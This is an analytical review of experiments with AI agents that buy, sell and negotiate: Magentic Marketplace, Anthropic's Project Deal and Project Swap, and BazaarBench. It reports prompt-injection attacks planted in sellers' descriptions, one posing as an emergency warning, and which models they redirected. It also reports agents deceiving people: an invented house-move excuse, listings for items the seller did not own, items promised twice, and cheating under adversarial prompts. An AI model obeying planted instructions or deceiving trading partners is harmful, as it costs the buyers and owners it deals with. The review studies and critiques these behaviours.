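Bansal and colleagues conclude that responding first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage and that sellers would gain more from speed than from quality. Whether the results support this depends on whether the competing offers differed in quality, and the researchers don't say whether the offers in the first-proposal test were identical. They report using three identical businesses in a separate test of position in the search results. Most of the leading models chose fairly evenly among the three, although Qwen3-4B favoured the third.

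If the offers were equally good, an agent that took the first one saved time without leaving its customer worse off. Such a test can show that the fastest of several equal businesses wins the sale, but not that a fast business would beat a better one. If the offers did differ, the researchers would need to report how much customers lost by not waiting.

The welfare experiment gives some reason to doubt the stronger claim. With perfect search, the three businesses charged different prices and some lacked a required amenity. An agent that ignored quality and took the first offer would have done about as well as one choosing among them at random. Yet the best models beat even a random choice among fully suitable businesses, so they must have responded to quality at some point. An agent may ask about prices and amenities in ordinary messages and decide which business it wants before it gets a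 formal offer. The first offer would then often come from the business it had already chosen, and accepting it would be sensible.

Waiting isn't always worthwhile, either. The researchers told each agent the average total price of the items it had to buy, so it could judge a single offer without seeing another. Suppose one more suitable offer is coming, and its price is equally likely to be anywhere between $15 and $25. If the first offer is $17, the next has a 20% chance of being cheaper, by $1 on average, so waiting saves 20 cents on average. If the first offer is $24, the next has a 90% chance of being cheaper, by $4.50 on average, so waiting saves $4.05 on average. A sensible agent might accept $17 at once but should wait at $24. The published acceptance rates can't distinguish this agent from one that would mistakenly accept $24 too.

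A test of whether speed beats quality would therefore have to make the later offer better by a known amount. If both offers meet every requirement and the second is $1 cheaper, an agent that takes the first has lost $1. The tester can then make the second offer $2, $5 or $10 cheaper and see when the agent starts to choose it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures marketing messages in a similar way, by the extra price each one can offset when a shopping agent chooses a product. The same method could express the advantage of answering first in dollars. If answering first let a business charge $10 more, rather than 10 cents more, the business would have a stronger reason to neglect quality.

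*A Cue's Hidden Price* also reports a strong bias towards options that come first, and argues that any test based on agents' choices must control for it. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests agents that make bookings, goes further by requiring a model to pass a check for order effects before trying to measure whether it prefers low prices, high quality or particular brands. Otherwise, a model that always takes the first option could appear to prefer luxury hotels just because one was listed first.

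### Do newer models still settle too soon?

No newer test repeats the competition between three offers, but several show 2026 models settling quickly when they negotiate with a single counterpart. The sellers in *PrefBench* settled quickly even though the prompt told them not to aim only for immediate acceptance and how many turns they had left. Kimi K2.6 ended all 7,500 of its negotiations in the first round.

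Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a follow-up published in May 2026, tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers. The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash, so differences in the scores came from the buyers. The seller's opening price was always above the buyer's maximum price, and the two sides had up to ten rounds to agree on a lower one.

The benchmark's main score is the buyer's share of the surplus. For the student's desk, a price of $70 would score 1 and $100 would score 0. The models almost always closed a deal, but every model's average score was at or near zero. Explicitly telling the models to work hard for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12, which would save the student $3.60, but barely changed GPT-4.1's. The models seem to have haggled only until the price was acceptable.

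This supports one part of Bansal and colleagues' earlier explanation, that their agents took the first offer that was good enough instead of looking for the best. The newer buyers behaved similarly, but they dealt with a single seller, so the result doesn't show whether they would miss a cheaper offer that arrived later from another seller.

Microsoft also added a score, called due diligence, for how the agent reached its deal. Software compares each action with the one a fixed set of rules would prescribe in the same position. The rules include gathering information before acting, opening with a favourable price and conceding only after trying better options. An agent that accepts the first offer and gets a bargain by luck scores well on price but poorly on diligence. The same check would help detect first-proposal bias, because an agent that takes the first offer can look competent when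 that offer happens to be the best.

A diligence score works only if its rules are sensible. If the seller won't go below $70 for the desk, an agent offered that price should accept at once. Rules that demanded a counteroffer would take points away for a good decision. In practice the agent doesn't know the seller's limit, so some bargaining is usually right. Even so, a diligence score is best read together with the money the agent saved or lost.

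### False claims and planted instructions

In the remaining experiment, a business put manipulative text in its public description, which a customer's agent would see in the search results before exchanging any messages with the business. Bansal and colleagues compared an honest description with five manipulative ones. One claimed false credentials, another used invented reviews and popularity claims, and a third used alarming language about rival businesses. The last two used prompt injection. The weaker one told agents to choose the business, and the stronger one also posed as an emergency message warning against competitors.

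The results are fairly easy to interpret because the agents' task was to find the lowest price that met every requirement. An award or many happy customers might reasonably sway a person choosing dinner, but the customers the agents were buying for hadn't asked for either. An agent that paid more for them would have departed from its instructions even if the claims had been true.

The researchers counted how many payments, out of a possible three, went to the manipulative business. The models fell into rough groups:

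| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect from any of the five descriptions |
| GPT-4.1 | Mostly resistant |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly resistant, but the stronger prompt injection affected it in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Prompt injection often redirected every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Prompt injection often redirected every payment, and false credentials and invented reviews also worked |
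| Qwen3-14B | Too few payments to tell |

One caption in the blog post by Bansal and colleagues describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which contradicts the paper. The chart above that caption shows GPT-4o, not GPT-4.1, so the caption probably names the wrong model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the false claims and planted instructions almost completely, but it nearly always took the first offer. If it does so even when a later offer is better, a business could win the sale by replying quickly, without deceiving the model.

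An agent that is nearly immune to these five descriptions might also still fall for others. The researchers wrote the attacks in advance and the market was static, so businesses couldn't change wording that failed, as real sellers could. But the market also lacked reviews, refunds and penalties, which might discourage a real business from inventing an award. Researchers could add refunds and reviews to the design to test whether they help.

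Counting payments also treats every redirected payment the same, however much it cost the customer. Suppose the best honest restaurant would have given her $22 of utility, but a planted instruction sends her to another that charges $20. If that restaurant meets all her requirements, she gets $20 of utility, so the manipulation cost her $2. If it lacks the outdoor seating she required, she loses the $20 she paid, so the manipulation cost her $42.

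An attack can also hurt customers without bringing the attacker any money. An agent might believe the warning about rival restaurants, distrust the one that issued it, and buy nothing. The customer would lose the $22 she could have gained, but the manipulative business would still receive no payments. Under the stronger prompt injection, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average number of payments to honest businesses appears to have fallen to 1.6 out of three. The harm to customers depends on whether the missing payments went to the manipulative business or were never made. Comparing consumer welfare with and without the manipulation would measure the harm in either case.

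### Why Qwen3-14B can't be called resistant

Qwen3-14B sent very few payments to anyone, so the low number it sent to the manipulative business isn't evidence that it is as safe as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers read seven of its trials. In some it stopped before paying, in some it criticised its own wrong actions while carrying them out, and in others it made too many purchases without any clear basis for choosing them. They suspect that their prompts suited the model badly but don't think better prompts would have solved every problem.

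A test can show whether an agent can be tricked into buying the wrong thing only if the agent is able to buy things. Suppose two agents each receive 30 orders. In an honest market, the first completes 28 of them and buys from one restaurant 9 times. After that restaurant plants an instruction in its description, the agent buys from it 25 times. The second agent completes one order in each market and never buys from that restaurant. The first agent is clearly susceptible to the instruction. The second may have recognised the attack, or it may have got stuck before the attack could make any difference.

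Counting only completed purchases doesn't solve the problem. The second agent made only one payment, so its share would be either 0% or 100%. A meaningful percentage would require many more completed orders, and even those might be unusually easy and unrepresentative of the rest.

Measuring lost welfare has the same problem. An agent that buys nothing gains nothing in either an honest market or a manipulated one, so its manipulation loss is zero, even though its baseline loss is everything the customer could have gained. A report should give both losses, because a small manipulation loss is reassuring only when the agent did reasonably well without manipulation.

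Qwen3-14B's results on first offers have the same flaw. The chart shows it accepting the first, second and third offers 0% of the time, which could be mistaken for a lack of first-proposal bias. The smaller but more recent Qwen3-4B did make payments, and it was vulnerable to manipulation and always took the first offer. Qwen3-14B might behave the same way if it could complete a purchase. A developer who fixed its payment problem could then see more money go to manipulative businesses and wrongly conclude that the fix had made the model more vulnerable to manipulation.

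## Project Deal: agents trading real belongings for their owners

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade real people's belongings. The experiment ran for a week in December 2025, and Anthropic published the results the following April. In Magentic Marketplace, by contrast, Bansal and colleagues invented the customers, so they could decide what each order was worth.

### One week, four markets

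Sixty-nine employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office volunteered. Each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent. Everyone had a $100 budget, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, plus what the agent had earned from sales and minus what it had spent.

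The agents traded in a channel on Slack, an office messaging service. Software gave them turns at random, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Owners couldn't step in, and agents never asked them to approve a price. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should use agents this way in the real world.

Four copies of the market ran at once, with the same people, belongings and instructions. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In Runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, then the company's smallest model, instead. Only the deals in Run A counted, but participants didn't learn this until they had answered a survey about all four runs. In Run A the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and their owners then met to exchange the goods.

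### Why Anthropic ran the same market more than once

In a single market, Opus users could have earned more than Haiku users just because they owned better things. Assigning the models at random makes this less likely, but with only 69 people, a few owners of expensive goods could still skew the result. Parallel markets largely remove this problem because someone who had Haiku in Run B and Opus in Run C offered the same items under the same instructions both times. Anthropic could therefore compare that person's results across the two runs.

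Repeated runs of the market also show how much chance matters. Runs A and D had the same people, goods and model, and the only obvious difference is that employees could watch Run A on Slack. Run A produced 186 deals and Run D produced 232. The Run D figure comes from subtracting Run A's deals and the 364 deals in the two mixed markets, which Anthropic's appendix breaks down by model, from the total of 782. A company that ran each design once could easily mistake a gap of 46 deals for an effect of the model.

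However, agents in the same market compete for the same buyers. Suppose an Opus agent sells a lamp to someone who would otherwise have bought one from a Haiku agent. Opus gains a deal and Haiku loses one, so the gap grows by two while the total stays the same. The experiment therefore measures the advantage of having Opus when others have Haiku, but not how many more deals people would make if everyone switched to Opus. Comparing total deals across markets doesn't show this either, because the two all-Opus markets differed from each other by more than their average differed from the mixed markets' average.

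### What the better model was worth

These are Anthropic's main estimates. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the two models performed equally well.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item, 44 items | $3.64 more | 0.011 |
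| Price received for the same item, all deals | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item, all deals | $2.45 less | 0.015 |

The extra deals are the strongest result. Participants in Run A averaged about 5.4 deals each, counting every deal for both buyer and seller, so two more is a large increase. The price estimates are less precise. The $2.68 seller advantage has a p-value of 0.030, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly $0.25 to $5.

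Opus improved the price by an average of $2.68 for sellers and $2.45 for buyers, or about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. Anthropic points out that a couple of dollars matters when the median price is $12, but the mean is the better comparison because the improvements are averages over all goods, including expensive ones. The direction of the effect matches earlier evidence from Zhu and colleagues that weaker agents get worse prices.

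The two figures for sellers come from different sets of deals. Anthropic got the $3.64 by averaging the price differences for the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku. This average doesn't account for which model was buying. If Opus sold a lamp to a Haiku buyer for $20 and Haiku sold it to an Opus buyer for $15, the whole $5 would be attributed to the Opus seller, although the weaker buyer may account for part of it.

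Anthropic calculated the $2.68 from all 782 deals, estimating the effects of the seller's model and the buyer's model together. It compared each item only with itself, so the evidence comes from the 161 items that sold at least twice. The all-Opus markets can't show a difference between models, but they help establish what each item usually sells for. The $2.68 is therefore the better estimate of what a seller gains from the model alone.

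The estimate could still overstate haggling skill. Anthropic randomly assigned the models but did not randomly match buyers with sellers, so Opus agents may have found more eager buyers. Owners would benefit from this too, but the gain would not appear in a test where two agents haggle over one product.

Individual sales varied far more than the averages. Anthropic's best-known example is a broken folding bicycle that went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Opus also asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several agents bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and settled for $35. The asking prices accounted for $20 of that $30 difference.

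The price advantage is also a transfer from one owner to the other. Based on the sum of Anthropic's two estimates, the price would rise by only 23 cents if a Haiku seller and a Haiku buyer both switched to Opus. Each owner would have a reason to pay for the stronger model, but neither would get a noticeably better price once both had it.

*CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee trade, found a similar transfer with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most as a roaster, $15,900, partly because it paid farmers about $4 a kilogram while other models paid $5 to $7. Because the farmers could sell to only two roasters, much of its lead came at their expense. Claude Opus 5.5 earned about a third as much as Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that a company's more expensive model isn't always the better trader.

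Practical Ecommerce doubts that online retailers with better selling agents would earn significantly more, since most online prices are fixed.

### What the owners noticed

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. A seller who got a very good price at the buyer's expense should therefore give a score far from 4. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* misread these scores as a sign that the agents struggled to get good deals.

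Averages on such a scale can also hide unfair deals. If 1 means unfair to the seller and 7 means unfair to the buyer, a Haiku user who sold a ruby too cheaply and overpaid for a bicycle might give scores of 2 and 6. Those average 4, the same as two fair deals. Testers can avoid this by asking each person how fair a deal was to them, and by reporting purchases and sales separately.

Anthropic also asked people to rank the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them ranked their Opus run higher. If people had no preference between the models, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Ratings of individual deals were 0.217 points higher for Opus on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

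Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, which is a little stronger than the evidence supports. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If 65% of all users preferred Opus, a survey of this size would fail to detect the preference about 70% of the time. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it, so some unhappy participants may have skipped it.

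The 11 people who preferred their Haiku run weren't necessarily mistaken. The rankings cover everything an agent bought and sold, and which goods it traded could easily matter more than a few dollars on each deal. Someone might rather pay a slightly high price for a bicycle she wanted than get a cheap lamp she didn't want.

Satisfaction is a poor measure of how well an agent trades, because people compare a result with what they expected rather than with the best result available. A seller who hoped for $30 for her ruby would be pleased with $35 if she never learned that another agent could get $65. The participants in Project Deal saw the results of all four markets before saying how satisfied they were. An ordinary user sees only one result, and so has even less chance of spotting a bad price.

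The other side can't easily tell which model it faces either. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026), an independent critique, notes that current payment standards can verify an agent's identity and authority to spend, but not which model it runs on. A marketplace could publish typical prices for similar goods, which would help an owner judge a deal without knowing anything about the models.

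Unlike prices, satisfaction reflects whether people wanted what they got. Anthropic asked participants whether they would pay for a service like this, and 46% said yes. That is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that the agents served those people well.

### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some participants wanted a tough negotiator, and one told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Others asked for a friendly one because they would be dealing with colleagues. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and classify each person's instructions as aggressive or not, then compared the results.

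Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Perhaps they owned better things, which would probably sell for more even if their agents haggled no harder. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic puts the difference at 95 cents, with a p-value of 0.275. It describes the outcome in that analysis as the share of the gap between the asking price and the minimum price, so the dollar figure is hard to interpret exactly. Aggressive sellers were also 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, but neither difference was statistically significant.

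The results are too imprecise to rule out an effect from aggressive instructions. Buyers with these instructions paid an estimated 56 cents more, but the p-value of 0.778 implies a 95% confidence interval from saving about $3.30 to paying about $4.50 extra. The instructions could therefore save or cost a buyer more than the $2.45 that Opus saved. Anthropic should say that it couldn't tell whether aggressive buyers paid less, rather than that they didn't.

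Anthropic's design was also weaker for testing instructions than for testing models. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions and kept them in all four markets, so it could not compare the same person's agent with and without the aggressive wording. Errors in Claude's classification could also have hidden part of any effect. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed. Instructions also made a large difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament, where many prompts were detailed strategies rather than requests to be tough.

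Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel published in September, dealt with much of this problem. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, and their agents traded for books the employees might like. Anthropic then re-ran every market dozens of times, and it varied the models and instructions itself. The model again affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. This supports the claim much better than Project Deal does, but only for the instructions Anthropic tried. Better-written instructions might have a larger effect.

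### A second snowboard and an invented chair

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic was impressed that Claude had modelled his taste so accurately from a short interview. But the agent either wasn't told that he had no use for a second one or didn't take it into account. Asking him another interview question or showing him the item before paying could have prevented the mistake.

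Project Swap measured this lack of knowledge directly. Each participant ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared the ranking with one the agent made after a five-minute chat. The agent and its owner agreed on which of two books was better 61% of the time. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would score 50%. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners, which more skilful negotiation would not fix.

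Another failure in Project Deal was an agent's false excuse. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and an agent discussing the offer apologised for its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place and now had "a whole conversation-starting chair situation". Anthropic says the details were made up, and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The two agents still arranged the outing, and the story did no obvious harm. In a sale, though, an invented house move might convince a buyer that the seller had to get rid of a sofa quickly.

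An agent may also invent things because its owner asked it to play a character. An employee called Rowan asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent said it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle, then told the seller that it didn't have much money and was just trying to make it in this world. Nobody was likely to take the cowboy seriously, but the pleas resemble the fake desperation that helped GPT-4 bargain in NegotiationArena. A test of honesty should therefore record whether the other side could have believed the story.

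### Friendly colleagues and a developer's own models

Anthropic describes Project Deal as a pilot with self-selected participants. They worked at an AI company, had volunteered to let an agent spend money for them, and knew they would meet the other traders at work. One asked his agent to be nice because he didn't want colleagues to see him as a haggler. Strangers on a classified-ads site have less reason to be considerate, so trading there might not produce the same prices or high satisfaction.

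Anthropic also tested only its own models, and it profits if customers believe that its more expensive model gets better deals. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* recommends taking the technical results seriously while considering the timing and wording of the announcement separately. This seems fair, particularly because Anthropic published several results that weakened its case, including the survey's lack of a clear preference for Opus. The critique also suggests that competing labs could cheaply copy the design with their own models. No outside team appears to have done so with real goods. Project Swap partly repeats the experiment, but it is also Anthropic's.

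The experiment provides little evidence about manipulation, because Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial and planted no dishonest traders in it. The differences between Opus and Haiku therefore reflect competence.

Some of the agents' habits would be risky in a less friendly market. Rowan's agent published its $100 budget in its first post. Another agent, told by its owner Mikaela to buy something for itself, offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned that it could spend anything under $5. The seller's agent, another Claude, responded with delight instead of asking for more. *Who Should Know What?*, which takes Project Deal as its starting point, shows how much the outcome can depend on the model when agents know each other's limits. It scored deals from 0 for no agreement to 1 for an equal split. Telling both agents each other's exact limits, rather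 than just whether a deal was possible, raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but cut Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17.

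## BazaarBench: broken promises and false claims in a second-hand market

The traders in Project Deal were colleagues who owned what they sold and met to hand it over. Strangers on a second-hand site have more opportunities to cheat each other, and an agent can also cheat someone through carelessness. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated such a site in *BazaarBench* and recorded each item's owner, its condition and the buyers its seller had promised it to. They could then check whether a completed sale was also honest.

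### One market, copied many times

Each market has 100 agents that both buy and sell. The researchers gave each agent an invented personality and trading history, and three to eight items from a public sample of eBay listings. One agent starts with several Apple phones, including an iPhone 8 that cost it $71, and wants to buy another phone for no more than $323. Agents can list items, send messages and photos, make offers, and arrange meetups or shipments.

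Three of these markets ran for 30 simulated days, with all agents using GPT-5.5 in the first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the second and GPT-5.4-mini in the third. The researchers then made 15 copies of each market. In every copy, they assigned the same 20 agents to the model being tested, left the other 80 on the original model, and ran the market for seven more days. They tested the three original models plus GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

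Each tested model traded under three sets of instructions. The ordinary instructions tell agents to list only items they own, describe each item's condition truthfully and keep personal information private. The deadline instructions add targets of three sales in five days and two purchases in three days, plus a $400 payment due soon, but tell agents that this pressure is no reason to break the rules. The adversarial instructions tell agents to take money from other traders, for example by listing items they don't own. The adversarial prompt still includes the ordinary rules, so these agents receive contradictory orders.

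Copying a saved market makes the three conditions comparable, much as the parallel markets in Project Deal did for Opus and Haiku. The tested agents start the seven days with the same goods, ratings, unfinished deals and trading partners in every copy, and only their instructions differ.

The copies can still diverge by chance. When the researchers repeated individual decisions with identical inputs, 4% to 8% of the actions changed. At a rate of 6%, two copies with the same instructions would have a 46% chance of differing in at least one of their first ten actions, and a single different sale can affect later ones.

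Wang and colleagues ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once, whereas Anthropic re-ran the markets in Project Swap dozens of times. The confidence intervals in BazaarBench show how much the results depend on which agents are counted, but not how much they would vary from run to run. Small differences between conditions therefore deserve little weight.

### Six failures

The researchers looked for six kinds of failure:

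| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Overstated condition | A seller lists a phone in "good" condition as "like new" |
| Unowned item | A seller lists a phone it doesn't have |
| Double promise | A seller promises its only phone to one buyer for $200 and to another for $210 |
| Premature confirmation | A buyer confirms a purchase before the parcel is due |
| Privacy or payment breach | An agent shares a phone number or asks to be paid outside the platform |
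| Unsupported reputation | A seller claims 200 five-star reviews but has none |

Some of these failures harm the buyer, such as a false description, while others harm the agent's owner, such as sending a photo that shows the owner's house number. Privacy and payment breaches were the most common failure for every tested model under ordinary instructions. Many were photos that the agent sent without choosing the privacy option. GPT-5.5 chose it for 150 of its 156 photos, and GPT-OSS-120B for none of its 61. A total across all six types of failure is therefore a poor measure of how honestly an agent sells.

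### Five stages, from a thought to a sale

Wang and colleagues also recorded which stage each failure reached. Suppose the platform's records list a seller's phone as "good". In its recorded reasoning, the seller considers calling the phone "like new" to get a higher price (stage one). It then submits a listing with that label, which counts as an attempt even if the platform blocks it (stage two). The platform publishes the listing, so buyers can find it (stage three). A buyer offers $200 (stage four). The seller accepts and arranges a shipment, and both sides confirm the sale once the delivery date arrives (stage five).

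Under adversarial instructions, GPT-5.4 considered overstating an item's condition in 1,025 cases and attempted it in 677. The platform published all 677 listings, buyers responded to 199, and 107 items sold. Counting only completed sales would miss the other 570 false listings, and counting every listing would overestimate how many buyers bought a misdescribed item.

The researchers count the first stage separately because an agent can commit a failure without considering it. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4-mini listed 22 items it didn't own, and its recorded reasoning included nothing about whether it owned them. An agent can also consider a failure and then not go through with it. Under the same instructions, GPT-5.4 considered overstating an item's condition 72 times but did so only twice.

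### What the records decide and what a judge decides

From the third stage onwards, software checks for the first three failures in the table by comparing what an agent did with the platform's records. The records show whether a seller has the phone, so nobody has to interpret its messages. GPT-5 judges premature confirmations, unsupported reputation claims and breaches in messages, and reads most of the recorded reasoning.

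People relabelled 200 of the judge model's decisions and agreed with 188. However, the judge could see which model it was assessing and which instructions the agent had received. It may have expected more misconduct from agents told to misbehave, so the failures that software can check are better evidence for comparing the conditions.

BazaarBench's software checks only the condition label, so a seller can choose "good" and then write "flawless, hardly used" in the description without failing the check. Every item that agents started with was also in good condition, so the benchmark can't show how honestly an agent would describe a phone with a cracked screen.

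### Two buyers for one tablet

All five models promised the same item to more than one buyer under ordinary instructions. In one case, a GPT-5.5 seller promised its only Galaxy tablet to a buyer for $27, then offered it to a second buyer as a backup. When the second buyer accepted, the seller wrote in its reasoning that this was "a potential double sale situation which is problematic", but confirmed both sales.

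This mistake is easy to make because the platform doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so the seller has to keep track of its own promises. The seller can see its accepted offers and scheduled meetups, but nothing marks an item as promised or sold. In another case, a GPT-5.4-mini seller relisted a wall charger it had already sold. Three buyers agreed to buy it, and the seller then made counteroffers to three more.

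If the site closed each listing after the first accepted offer, it would prevent many double promises, whichever model was selling. But the site's design doesn't explain all of them, because agents sometimes made another promise while the earlier ones were on screen. Under ordinary instructions, tested agents were shown two or more accepted deals for one listing 207 times, and in 34 of those cases the seller accepted or countered another offer on it.

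The saved markets could help show whether agents promise the same item twice because they keep poor records or because they disregard buyers. A tester could run one set of copies unchanged, mark promised items clearly in a second, and reserve them automatically in a third. If marking the items stopped the double promises, the agents had probably lost track of what they had promised. If the agents kept promising items that were clearly marked as taken, the platform would need to reserve them.

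BazaarBench also defines a double promise more strictly than some people would. It counts any second accepted offer, even if the second buyer knows they are a backup in case the first doesn't turn up. A human seller might reasonably make that arrangement, and it misleads nobody. BazaarBench also counts the failure as carried through if either deal is later cancelled, so not every double promise that reached the fifth stage was a double sale.

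### More promises under deadlines

Deadlines increased the number of attempted double promises from 71 to 107. But the tested sellers also made more deals, up from 916 to 1,084, which gave them more chances to promise an item twice. The table shows the attempts and, in brackets, the number per 100 deals.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7 (3.5) | 15 (5.8) |
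| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 (7.0) | 12 (9.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 (7.5) | 30 (11.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 (8.5) | 13 (9.8) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28 (11.5) | 37 (12.2) |
| All five | 71 (7.8) | 107 (9.9) |

Total attempts rose by 51%, but the rate per deal rose by only 27%. For GPT-5.4-mini, most of the increase came from making more deals. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made one more attempt, which could easily be chance because each condition ran only once per market.

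The study's main measure was the share of tested sellers' deals that both sides confirmed even though the item was unavailable or its condition was overstated. Under pressure, that share fell from 15.4% to 13.8%, a drop within the margin of error. The deadlines also did little for the agents' owners. The share of agents that met both the buying and selling targets rose only from 7% to 12%, even though agents under ordinary instructions didn't know about the targets.

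Buyers in a hurry may have been more exposed to other agents' broken promises. The share of tested buyers' completed purchases in which the seller had overstated the item's condition, listed an item it didn't own or promised the item to someone else was 19.3% when buyers were in a hurry, up from 13.5%. In nearly all of these purchases, the seller had promised the item to someone else. The increase appeared in only two of the three markets, and its p-value after correction for the number of comparisons was 0.060, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

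### Agents told to cheat

The adversarial instructions had a much larger effect. These are the shares of tested sellers' deals that both sides confirmed despite an unavailable item or an overstated condition:

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
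| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

The overall increase is too large for chance alone to explain, and it appeared in all three markets. GPT-5.4 accounted for almost half of the bad sales under adversarial instructions. Excluding that model, the share still rose from 15.8% to 24.4%.

The totals understate how much the instructions changed the agents' conduct. Under ordinary instructions, 141 sales (15.4% of deals) were bad, and in 126 of them the seller had already sold the item to somebody else, which the platform makes easy. The other 15 (1.6% of deals) involved an overstated condition or an item the seller had never held. Under adversarial instructions, sales of this second kind rose to 244 (22% of deals), which accounts for nearly all the increase in bad sales.

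GPT-5.5's share rose by about three percentage points, within the margin of error. The model may have followed the ordinary rules against lying when the two sets of instructions conflicted. GPT-5.4-mini's share hardly changed either, but that is weaker evidence of honesty, because it listed 22 items it didn't own under both sets of instructions. A tester who looked only at the change between the two sets would rate a model that is careless under both as highly as one that refuses to cheat.

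The wording of the instructions may also have affected the results. They gave the agent a "red-team role", meaning the role of a tester who deliberately attacks a system. GPT-5.4 might have cheated more readily because it took this for an authorised exercise, and GPT-5.5 might have refused because the instructions were so openly harmful. A dishonest owner would more likely ask the agent to call a worn phone "like new". Testing several such requests would show whether the gap between the two models remains.

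The increase in the share of bad sales also varied between markets. It was 24.5 percentage points where the other 80 agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only 5.2 points where they ran on GPT-5.4-mini. These markets also had different goods and histories, so the difference can't be attributed to the buyers' model alone. Still, the variation is a good reason not to treat 33.4% as a fixed property of the tested models.

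### Completed sales and safe sales

A test that counted completed deals would have missed most of this. The platform recorded 86% of deals as completed under ordinary instructions and 83% under adversarial ones. Both sides had confirmed these sales, but that doesn't prove the buyer received the promised item.

Buyers at a meetup could use a tool to inspect an item before confirming. The tool returned a quality value stored with the listing, but if the item didn't exist, the software generated a value that matched the seller's description. One GPT-OSS-120B seller listed a like-new Dyson vacuum cleaner for $150 and noted in its reasoning, "It's phantom (we don't own)." A buyer agreed to pay the full price and used the tool to inspect the nonexistent vacuum cleaner.

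Wang and colleagues therefore audited the completed sales after the simulation. They assumed that a real inspection would have revealed a missing or overstated item and that the buyer would have refused it. If the buyer had inspected before confirming, the audit cancelled the bad sale and the seller earned nothing. Otherwise, the sale stood. Every bad sale that stood was a shipment, because the platform offers no inspection for shipped goods.

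The audit changes the results considerably:

| Measure | Ordinary instructions | Adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed, before the audit | 86% | 83% |
| Deals completed, after the audit | 70% | 56% |
| Weekly earnings per agent, before the audit | $20.19 | $32.80 |
| Weekly earnings per agent, after the audit | $17.65 | $18.18 |

Before the audit, cheating appeared to raise earnings by more than 60%. Most of that gain came from items the sellers had never held, because the full price of a nonexistent item counted as profit. The audit removed nearly all of those sales, and the remaining difference of 53 cents was well within the margin of error. After the audit, GPT-5.4, which cheated most, earned $21.95 a week under ordinary instructions and $6.85 under adversarial ones.

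These earnings figures are less reliable than the counts of bad sales. They leave out second sales of the same item and sales where the item's recorded cost was more than ten times its price. In a calculation that included every completed sale, cheating again brought higher earnings before the audit but not after it. But when the researchers dropped their special treatment of very high costs, the difference before the audit was no longer statistically significant.

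The assumption that buyers would refuse bad goods seems reasonable, since buyers cancelled 31 of the 38 deals under adversarial instructions in which the inspection did return a value below the advertised condition. But the audit doesn't re-run the market with a working inspection, so it doesn't account for how sellers might respond. A seller might cheat less or find another buyer for the same item, and either could change its earnings.

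The audit suggests that effective inspections can remove the gain from cheating, but this result also depends heavily on buyers meeting sellers. Under adversarial instructions, buyers inspected the item in 356 of the 370 bad sales. On a site where most goods travel by post, far fewer buyers could inspect before confirming, and cheating might remain profitable unless the site offered refunds.

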